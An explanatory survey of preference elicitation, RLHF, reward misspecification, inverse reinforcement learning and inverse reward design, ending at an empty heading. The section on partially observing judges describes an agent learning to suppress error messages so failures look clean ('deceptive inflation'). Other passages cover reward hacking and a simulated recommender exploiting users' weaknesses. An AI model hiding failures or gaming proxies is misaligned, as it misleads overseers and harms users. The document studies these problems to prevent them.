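# Inferring what people want beyond what they say: latent preference elicitation and errors in human feedback

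## Stated objectives, latent preferences and how they come apart

Latent preference elicitation is a group of methods for finding out what people want from an AI system beyond what they have told it. A person who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" wants fewer icons on the screen but also wants to keep the files, which they don't mention. An assistant that deletes every file has followed the request literally. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, used this case to illustrate an assistant that misunderstands its task (OpenAI, 2025).

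The request is a stated objective, something a person explicitly gives the system. Written reward functions (formulas that score what the system does), ratings, and choices between two outputs are also stated objectives. The wish to keep the files is a latent preference because it is relevant to the task but missing from the stated objective, so the system has to infer it. Elicitation is any procedure for getting information about preferences from a person, whether by asking, showing or observing. Misspecification is a mismatch between the objective a system learns or receives and what the person wants.

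Developers are still working out how far a system should look beyond a user's literal words. In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a case in which a user wants a message to colleagues about changing restaurant, and ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy that the user mentioned in a different conversation. The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the person's judgement with its own, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook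 around five core values*.

### From human judgements to a trained model

Preferences can also be lost earlier, when a developer trains a chatbot on the judgements of many people. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model on good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers score higher.

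The survey gives an example of such a comparison from the PRISM dataset. Someone asked two chatbots who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer, but the comparison doesn't show whether that was because it was up to date, because it was fuller, or because it recommended checking. A reward model has to infer from many such choices which of these features people were responding to.

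Turning choices into scores also takes a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and P is the chance that a person picks A. Equal rewards give 50%. If r_A is higher by 1, P is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, P is about 95%. Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse to search for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If A beat B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1.

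The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only differences in reward. They can rank two answers without showing whether either is good.

Developers then train the chatbot to maximise the fitted score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) stresses that this score is a proxy for the true reward, which would capture what people want but remains unobserved. If the proxy is faulty, training hard enough on it will produce answers that score well but serve people badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. With this penalty, the optimal chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's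 fitted score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ allows harder optimisation of the score.

The damage from a slightly wrong reward depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for departing from the chatbot's starting behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum of the answer's true acceptability and something spurious. Suppose the spurious part is length, and true acceptability carries 70% of the weight. A short answer is acceptable to people 90% of the time and gets nothing for length, so its reward is 0.63. A long answer is acceptable 60% of the time and gets full marks for length, so its reward is 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. A chatbot that starts by giving each answer half the time satisfies people 75% of the time. With λ at 0.1, training makes it give the long answer 71% of the time, and acceptance drops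 to 69%. With λ at 0.03, it gives the long answer 95% of the time, and acceptance drops to 61%. In the paper's own two-answer example, training also lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward appeared to predict acceptability beforehand.

Changing the training method does not remove the difficulty. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Liu and colleagues show that it still relies on the Bradley–Terry link between rewards and choices. Other developers have a language model make the comparisons, sometimes guided by a short list of written principles. This saves human labour, but Rawat observes that the resulting preferences then come from the model that did the labelling rather than from a sample of people.

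### Four sources of misspecification

**The objective omits something.** As in the desktop case, the person has a preference and could state it if asked, but did not think to. The natural remedy is to ask, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the question. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) presents a method based on preference dimensions, which are attributes of an action that affect which option a user prefers. For a robot serving drinks, these might be temperature, sweetness and healthiness. A language model looks through a set of example situations, lists the dimensions on which the available actions differ, and removes those already settled in the conversation. If the user has said that cold drinks are best, only sweetness and healthiness are left to ask about. This keeps the questions few and relevant, but the system will never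 ask about a preference that none of the examples involves. When the stated objective is a reward function and its author is unavailable, a system can instead treat the function as evidence of what its author wanted.

People who know what they want can still give feedback that does not match it. Rawat mentions labellers who are inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and even a conscientious labeller may judge the same pair of answers differently on another day. A common adjustment to the Bradley–Terry model accounts for such errors by multiplying the reward gap between two answers by a number β, which represents the judge's reliability. At a gap of 1, a judge picks the better answer 88% of the time if β = 2, 62% if β = 0.5, and 50% if β = 0.

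This repair is limited because β and the gap enter the formula only as a product. A careless judge with a strong preference (β = 0.5, gap 2) picks the preferred option 73% of the time, and so does an average judge with a milder preference (β = 1, gap 1). Telling them apart takes several judges or a different kind of signal, such as response time. Liu and colleagues also question using a single β per person, because a person's reliability can vary with the kind of prompt.

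The right elicitation method depends on the kind of error. Repeating a question averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers, because the judge will tend to show the same bias each time. Addressing that bias requires asking about the criterion behind the judgments. When people answer strategically, their incentives need to change. Rawat points to older payment schemes from economics that can reward truthful subjective reports even when nobody can verify them.

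**The judge lacks information.** People usually rate advice before following it. A shopper may ask for a colour that is out of stock, or may not know that a product comes in a version they would much prefer. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on tasks they do with a user, includes preferences of this kind, which users cannot express until the agent shows them something relevant. Even well-chosen direct questions fail here, because the person doesn't have an answer yet. They first need to see the options or how things turned out.

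An agent that decides what to show a person also influences what that person ends up wanting. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the person already had the preference and only needed the facts to express it, or whether it is a constructed preference, one that the person formed while answering and that different wording would have changed.

The basic Bradley–Terry fit assumes that everyone who supplied a comparison shares one set of rewards. Suppose half the labellers strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones. The fitted reward gap between a short and a long answer is then zero, just as it would be if the labellers had no preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an averaged reward cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That overstates the problem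 when there are many judgements of the same pair, since unanimity drives the gap up and an even split holds it at zero.

Such data leaves out hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but goes unrecorded, such as who was judging or by which criterion. Elicitation can recover some of it by finding out what an individual user wants. But even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements, by the same paper's count, and users number in the billions, so a system has to learn each new user's preferences from a handful of questions. Better information about who wants what also cannot determine whose wishes a shared model should serve. Rawat argues that pooled training settles this anyway, through an aggregation rule that nobody chose openly.

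These sources can all produce the same data. If 73% of judgments favor A over B, the reason could be a mild preference that everyone shares, a strong preference among careless judges, a choice that people would reverse if they knew more, or a split in which 73% of people firmly prefer A and 27% just as firmly prefer B. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a method based on the wrong one can make the learned objective worse while still fitting the recorded choices well.

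### Three yardsticks for an unobservable target

Checking whether elicitation has made an objective more accurate requires a benchmark. The true preference is not available, so researchers use one of three substitutes.

In some studies, the researcher sets the preference to be found. The researcher writes a profile, gives it to a simulated user (a program, usually a language model, that answers questions as the profile directs), and checks whether the system under test can recover it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses this design, with language models playing the user and judging the result. Because the right answer is known exactly, the researcher can count what the system found, what it missed and how many questions it needed. The researcher can also rerun the test with a single thing changed. Such a study can show whether a method works when a definite preference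 exists and the user reports it faithfully. It cannot show that people hold preferences so definite, or that they would answer as the program does. Simulations that generate choices from the Bradley–Terry formula and then fit that formula to them have the same limitation, since their model of human choice is correct by construction.

Another substitute is the person's own later answers. A system questions someone, infers their preferences, and tries to predict choices it has not seen. Here the preferences belong to a real person, and success shows that the system has learned something that person will express again. Inconsistency lowers the best attainable score, but by less than the rate at which the person contradicts themselves. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time, with independent slips, will agree with themselves on only 82% of repeated questions, but a system that always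 predicts their usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A more serious weakness is that later answers can share the faults of earlier ones. If the person lacked the same facts on both occasions, or if the questioning shaped their later answers, the system scores well by reproducing the mistake.

The last is a measured outcome, such as whether the task got finished, whether the buyer kept the product, or whether the person was better off a month later. Outcomes can reveal what people's answers miss, especially when people judged without knowing the consequences, and a controlled experiment can establish that an elicitation method changed those outcomes. But choosing which outcome to measure is itself stating an objective, and it can omit things people care about, as when a diet assistant helps its users lose weight but makes their meals less enjoyable. An improved outcome also does not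 show that the system inferred the preference correctly, because better advice could have produced the same improvement without any insight into the person.

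## Theory: what behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

Every elicitation method infers preferences from behaviour, even if that behaviour is only answering a question. Theorists have therefore asked whether unlimited data of a particular kind would single out one preference, given a human model. This is the problem of identifiability. Most of the results come from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Economists work on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities.

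### One choice, three readings

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the most general negative result. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Together they produce a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person would do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward from it.

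Take someone who orders tea whenever a café offers tea and coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward produce that policy:

| Reading | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What a helper should bring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Coffee |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever the reward | Either |

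A thousand more orders would fit all three readings equally well, and a longer menu wouldn't help distinguish them either. If the person chooses cocoa over tea, cocoa has a reward of 2 under the rational reading and −2 under the anti-rational reading, while the habit reading adds a rule that the person picks cocoa over tea.

The same trick works for any policy and any reward function. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy fits the behaviour whatever reward it is paired with, so the behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so observing more behaviour would not help. They also use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant can do when it does not know the reward. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is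 at least half the worst possible loss.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the person's ranking unchanged. Potential shaping is less obvious. It adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, suitably discounted, when the person leaves, so the changes cancel over time and behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that even unlimited data from an expert determines the reward only up to a term of this kind. Watching people in several environments can narrow that ambiguity, a result that Skalse and Abate (2024) credit to Cao and colleagues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Such observations need not narrow the planner ambiguity, since a planner can contain a different habit or mistake for each environment.

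### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't eliminate the anti-rational tea drinker, even though it looks contrived. They use the standard formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

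Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour yields the policy with one short added instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The habit reading is almost exactly this minimum length, because it consists of the policy's own program and a few extra bits for ignoring the reward. Another pair of about the same length gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this reading the person never makes a mistake, so someone who spills their tea must have wanted to spill it.

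A sensible account of the person has to contain more than a degenerate one. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong it is, for which goods and in whom. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that sensible pairs of planner and reward are probably much longer than degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", but their other argument doesn't depend on it. Reversing the sign of every reward in a sensible pair, and having the planner reverse it again before acting, gives the same behaviour and makes the program only a few bits longer. So even if sensible pairs turned out to be short, simplicity would barely distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

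Armstrong and Mindermann grant that program length depends on the programming language, and that a contrived language could express the sensible pair as a single symbol. They therefore restrict the claim to languages in which basic operations such as negation and taking a maximum have short programs. Simplicity also fails to identify the sensible pair when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

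Something else has to select the pair, and they call it a normative assumption: a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, that behaviour alone cannot establish. One such assumption, that people usually choose what they prefer, rules out the anti-rational tea drinker. They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his manner. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether she consulted the cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if the variable called "cards" really referred to cards. A human brain has no such labels. Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can still add information beyond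 the decision itself. For example, the diffusion model of choice uses response time to estimate how strongly someone prefers an option.

### How far shared assumptions go

People routinely infer each other's preferences from behaviour. Someone who sees a dinner guest reach for the salt and knock over a glass knows that the guest wanted the salt and hit the glass by accident. If the theorem implied that such inferences were impossible, that would count against the theorem.

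Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer each other's preferences, but argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so those who succeed must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly argues that every learner must start with some built-in bias, and that evolution has supplied part of the human one. Human success therefore shows that an observer with the right assumptions can infer preferences, but not that a machine could learn those assumptions from behaviour alone.

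For some tasks, a crude assumption about how people choose is good enough. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used Google Maps data on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The method assumes that people choose routes more or less sensibly given what they want, which is roughly true for driving. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

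Other tasks need many more assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples that sound too obvious to write down, such as the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Others concern conflicts within one person, such as the assumption that moral values outrank matters of taste. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand and argue that value learning has to be at least semi-supervised, meaning that at least some of the data must be labelled. Human writing is full of such labels, because people constantly describe one another's actions as slips, habits or sacrifices. A language model trained on that writing plausibly absorbs many of the assumptions the theorem requires, along with the errors that most writers share about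 what motivates other people.

The more serious limit is that people only partly share these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann collect several older studies that show this. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people a well-known puzzle about risky choices and found that they disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's accounts of their own values can also shift with the order of the questions. Observers agree about the spilled glass but much less about whether a cautious investor is prudent or merely frightened, and a system has to determine which it is before deciding whether to correct for the investor's caution.

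The theorem also applies to asking people what they want, since an answer is also behaviour. The statement "I like tea" is as consistent with an anti-rational tea drinker as with a rational one. An interviewer has to assume that people generally try to describe their wishes truthfully. Few would dispute this weak assumption, and it rules out the most perverse readings. It does not establish whether a sincere answer rests on a false belief or was made up on the spot.

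Correcting for people's mistakes requires a model of those mistakes, and a system can also use that model to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that chose one of 1,000 videos a day for each of 150 users. A user's chance of finishing a video depended equally on how well it matched their preferences and how well it exploited their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. A system given both the preferences and the weaknesses, and built only to maximise finished videos, got users to finish 77% of them. It left users worse off, at −2.4 on a scale where doing something else scored 0. A system that always chose the video the user would prefer got users to finish 46% and left them at about +3. This conflict between finished videos and users' benefit is built into the simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how common it is, but they show that an accurate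 human model helps the user only if the system's goal is to benefit the user.

### What a slightly wrong human model costs

Any model of a person that a system uses will be somewhat wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulation that assuming the wrong model of a person did far more damage than the person's irrationality itself. In one example, a walker who looks only four steps ahead heads for a small reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the walker is roughly rational infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

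Even a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward determines whether they favour low or high numbers. This person favours low numbers but greatly overvalues a very narrow range next to 1. Because the range is so narrow, their overall behaviour barely departs from the learner's model. But if the only recorded choice falls in that range, the learner concludes that they favour high numbers. Hong and colleagues prove that, if the actions form a continuum, such a person exists for any human model and any dataset. The departure from the model can be arbitrarily small while the true reward is at least half the possible range away from the inferred one.

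They regard this as unlikely in practice, since it needs a bias aimed at precisely the recorded actions. Under two further conditions they obtain a guarantee:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the mismatch between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as a candidate reward moves away from the best one. With c = 2 and D = 0.04, the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving D lowers this limit to 0.14.

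The first condition is that the data single out one reward, which rules out the ambiguity in the earlier tea drinker example. The second, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if an action becomes less appealing as some reward rises, it cannot become more appealing again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even in a three-by-three grid. In their example, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

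Hong and colleagues found smaller errors in their experiments than in the worst case. They first simulated people who misjudged the physics or undervalued the future in grid worlds and a moon-landing game. The error in the learned reward was small whenever the learner's model of the person was nearly right. They then recorded 10 real people playing the landing game, most of whom misjudged gravity and crashed too early. They trained a program to imitate the group, and the reward error shrank as they moved the learner's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards that imitation. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the model improved by moving straight towards the truth, which a researcher who doesn't know the truth cannot arrange. The paper also guarantees only that a better model lowers the upper limit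 on the error. The error itself can still rise within that limit, so the guarantee is weaker than the paper's conclusion that better models steadily improve the learned reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from its assumptions each standard human model tolerates, given unlimited data. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. The noisy-choice model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to sequences of actions, finds the best course of action for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their remaining errors follow. When the goal is to recover the person's full ranking of policies, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β, the person's reliability.

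Neither result covers a mistake about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose someone can have 100 now or 104 next year, and values next year's rewards at 0.96 of today's. Waiting is worth 99.84 to them, so they slightly prefer the money now, though a noisy chooser would still wait 46% of the time. A learner that is given the correct value of the immediate payment but uses a discount factor of 0.95 would infer from this behaviour that the later payment is worth 105.1 when it arrives. An assistant that plans with this estimate and the correct discount factor then values waiting at 100.9 and recommends it. The error of 0.01 reverses the advice because the two options are worth nearly the same to the person, so a small error in the value of one can change which ranks higher.

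Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward very different from the true one in any environment where actions make a difference. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. No standard model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, and at 0.5 two rewards have little to do with each other. The same holds for a tiny error about how actions lead to outcomes.

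By contrast, Hong and colleagues derived a bound that grows only in proportion to the error in the discount factor. The two results are compatible. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the Hong bound on D is 20, which is far too loose to be informative. The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in the reward function, and Skalse and Abate object that a reward function with tiny values and its negative are numerically close but rank everything in opposite orders.

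The main difference is the number of reward functions considered. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible reward, including those in which large quantities nearly cancel. Restricting the candidates can remove the problem cases. In an example from their earlier paper, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policy is best if only one event carries any reward. But the restriction is itself an assumption about what people want, and it does harm if the true reward lies outside it. The errors also matter most when a system uses the learned reward in a new setting. An assistant that kept the mistaken factor of 0.95 and faced the same offer would make the same choice as the person.

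### Judges who see only part of the work

RLHF relies on judgements of what the AI did, and the basic theory assumes that the judge saw all of it. If so, noisy comparisons reveal the total reward of every course of action up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the judge sees only part of what the AI did, such as a log file, and fills in the rest from their own beliefs.

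Ordinary RLHF then rewards whatever looks good to the judge. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the judge doesn't suspect this, they rate a failed installation with a clean log above one with visible errors, and the agent learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In another example, the judge is too suspicious of silence, so the agent produces long logs that the judge would rather not read, to show that it did the work. They call this overjustification. They prove that if what the judge sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, then a policy that is optimal for ordinary RLHF but not for the person must show at least one of the two faults.

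Telling the learner what the judge could see, and what they believed about the rest, corrects the human model but can leave some ambiguity. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the judge considers these two cases equally likely, and values a success without suppression at 10 and one with suppression at 4. All their comparisons then reflect the average, 7. A second judge with the same beliefs but values of 2 and 12 would make the same choices, yet would want the agent to suppress errors every time. More comparisons of these logs could not distinguish the two judges.

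In general, the learner cannot detect a change to the rewards if, for everything the judge might see, the change averages out to zero under the judge's beliefs. Here the change is −8 for one kind of success and +8 for the other. The change must also be one that could arise from adding up rewards for individual states, and this requirement sometimes removes the ambiguity altogether. A state has the same reward wherever it occurs, so comparisons in which the judge sees it clearly can determine its value where it is hidden, as in the example with the long logs.

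Lang and colleagues tested the repair with a simulated judge in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version given the judge's beliefs found it in three settings, although in one of those the theory left the answer open and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, a small error about the judge's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. How much the error can grow depends on the case, and the bound becomes very loose when the judge's view is close to leaving an ambiguity. These results assume a single judge with fixed standards. When many judges with different standards contribute, the fitted scores follow a Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats the others.

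A learner still has to find out what the judge believes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier attempts to infer goals and false beliefs together, including one by Gong and Zhang (2020). Inferring both brings back a smaller version of the planner problem, since someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike it or think it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from behaviour, just as its reward is.

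Other recent work does not require a perfect model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes using a belief model that "covers" the judge's, meaning one rich enough to express it, instead of an exact copy. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that is itself unsure what state the world was in when people made their comparisons. The learner's mistakes about the state add a bounded term to the error in the reward, on top of the usual error from limited data. Neither approach recovers a distinction that the judge could not observe, so a judge who cannot see suppressed errors still needs a better view or a chance to ask the agent what it did.

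### People who are still learning what they like

The results so far treat the person's policy as fixed, but someone who has just joined a film service may be trying out genres to discover their own taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found that what an observer can infer while the person is still learning depends on how the person learns.

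Suppose first that the person's average shortfall from their best option shrinks towards zero, with no other assumption about how they choose. An observer who copies the person's latest choice can then identify the best option, and loses at most slightly more in total than the person does. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how rewarding each option is. If someone tries every genre and settles on thrillers, the observer learns that thrillers come first, but not whether comedies were a close or distant second.

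Now suppose that the person's estimates of their own rewards become accurate over time but their choices stay noisy. If they end up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 gives a reward gap of 1 between the two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who tracks these frequencies can recover the rewards with an average error that shrinks towards zero, provided the observer knows β and fixes an arbitrary zero point. The extra information comes entirely from the person's inconsistency, and the observer needs the right human model to interpret it correctly. A recommender doesn't need this information if it only has to put the favourite genre first. If thrillers cost twice as much as comedies, however, it needs to know the size of the gap, and it would have to ask a person who has stopped choosing comedies.

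## Simulations that treat a written reward function as evidence

Writing a reward function is also behaviour, so a system can use the function to infer what its writer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave this idea its standard form. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function produces good routes on test maps made of dirt, grass and targets. But Alice never thought of lava, so her function has no deliberate penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into lava when it encounters some.

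People interpret each other less literally. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. We can interpret Alice's reward function in a similar way by considering what else she could have written. A function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same routes on every map she tested, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

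### From one proxy to several possible rewards

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is likely to write a proxy if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true w) = exp(β × expected true reward) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of true weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The expected true reward is the value, under w, of the routes the proxy produces in training. β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies, and Z(w) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities of all possible proxies sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a candidate w is proportional to this likelihood times its prior probability.

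Suppose a route has two features, the number of grass cells and the number of lava cells it crosses. The training environment has no lava. Alice can write the reward weights (−1, 0), which give a training route with no grass, or (+1, 0), which give one with three grass cells. She writes (−1, 0). The robot starts with three equally likely candidates for the true reward and uses β = 1.

| Candidate true reward (grass, lava) | Value of the route with no grass | Value of the route with three grass cells | Chance that Alice writes (−1, 0) | Posterior |
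| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| (−1, −10) | 0 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| (+1, 0) | 0 | +3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On a new map, the short route crosses one lava cell and a detour crosses two grass cells. The expected penalty is 0.49 × 10, or 4.9, for the lava and about 0.95 for each grass cell, or 1.9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Under the literal proxy, the lava has no penalty and the detour has a penalty of 2, so a literal robot crosses the lava.

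Alice's choice left the odds between the first two candidates unchanged, so the robot hasn't learned from her that lava is bad. The lava penalty came from the prior. The inference prevents the robot from reading a preference into a number that Alice had no reason to think about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes a related uncertainty to the designer herself. She could write down her preferences given enough time, but before she starts she doesn't know which formula expresses them.

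### The cost of the normalising constant

Z(w) adds up exp(β × expected true reward) over every proxy Alice could have written. With two proxies, Z is 1 + 0.05 if she dislikes grass and 1 + 20.1 if she likes it. The route with no grass is worth 0 under all three candidates, so the numerator is always 1, and only Z differs between a person who dislikes grass and one who likes it.

A realistic designer could write infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the route it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over possible routes, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot finds the route that Alice's proxy produces in training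 and treats that route as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, so a larger β leads to a more confident conclusion. This shortcut makes sense because, under the method's own assumption, a proxy is only a statement about good behaviour in training.

### Planning for the worst case

In the worked example, the robot avoided the lava by averaging over the candidates, which worked because one candidate penalised lava and none rewarded it. Suppose we add a fourth candidate, (−1, +10), with the same prior probability as the others. The three candidates that penalise grass now have a posterior probability of 0.33 each, and the expected value of lava is 0. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore goes straight across, as the literal robot did.

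Risk-averse planning uses the spread of the posterior as well as its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest reward under any of those weights is highest. The lowest reward is −10 for the lava route and −2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

The planner can look for the worst weights once for the whole route or separately for every cell. The cell-by-cell version is more cautious, since it can combine the worst parts of several candidates, and it was much more robust in preliminary tests. The planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route is best in the worst case, though it never changes which is best on average. The most successful reference point was the average feature counts from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to what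 Alice saw. This is sensible only where such behaviour is still possible and good.

### Lavaland

The first tests took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, target and lava cells. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots using inverse reward design with a robot that optimised the proxy literally, and measured the share of test runs in which each entered lava.

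In the two proof-of-concept conditions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. One tested for side effects. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot could not trust the weight in the proxy. The other imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training, but at test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot could not tell from training which sensor mattered to Alice, so, being risk-averse, it went to targets that both sensors identified as targets. In both conditions, inverse reward design kept the robot out of lava far more reliably than the literal proxy did.

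Real robots seldom have a built-in lava indicator, so the harder conditions gave the robot 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. Alice valued targets at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the raw numbers. The results essentially matched the proof of concept, because rewards that happened to penalise lava explained her training behaviour as well as the one she wrote. In another version, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attached rewards to the labels, and all the methods did much worse. The classifier often labelled at least one lava cell as a target, and the robot had to infer a reward over raw numbers from routes planned using those labels.

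The measure favours caution, since a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers also drew the proxy rewards at random or set them by hand instead of having a human designer write them, so the experiments test the inference and the planner but not the assumption about how people write rewards.

### Asking the designer to choose between reward functions

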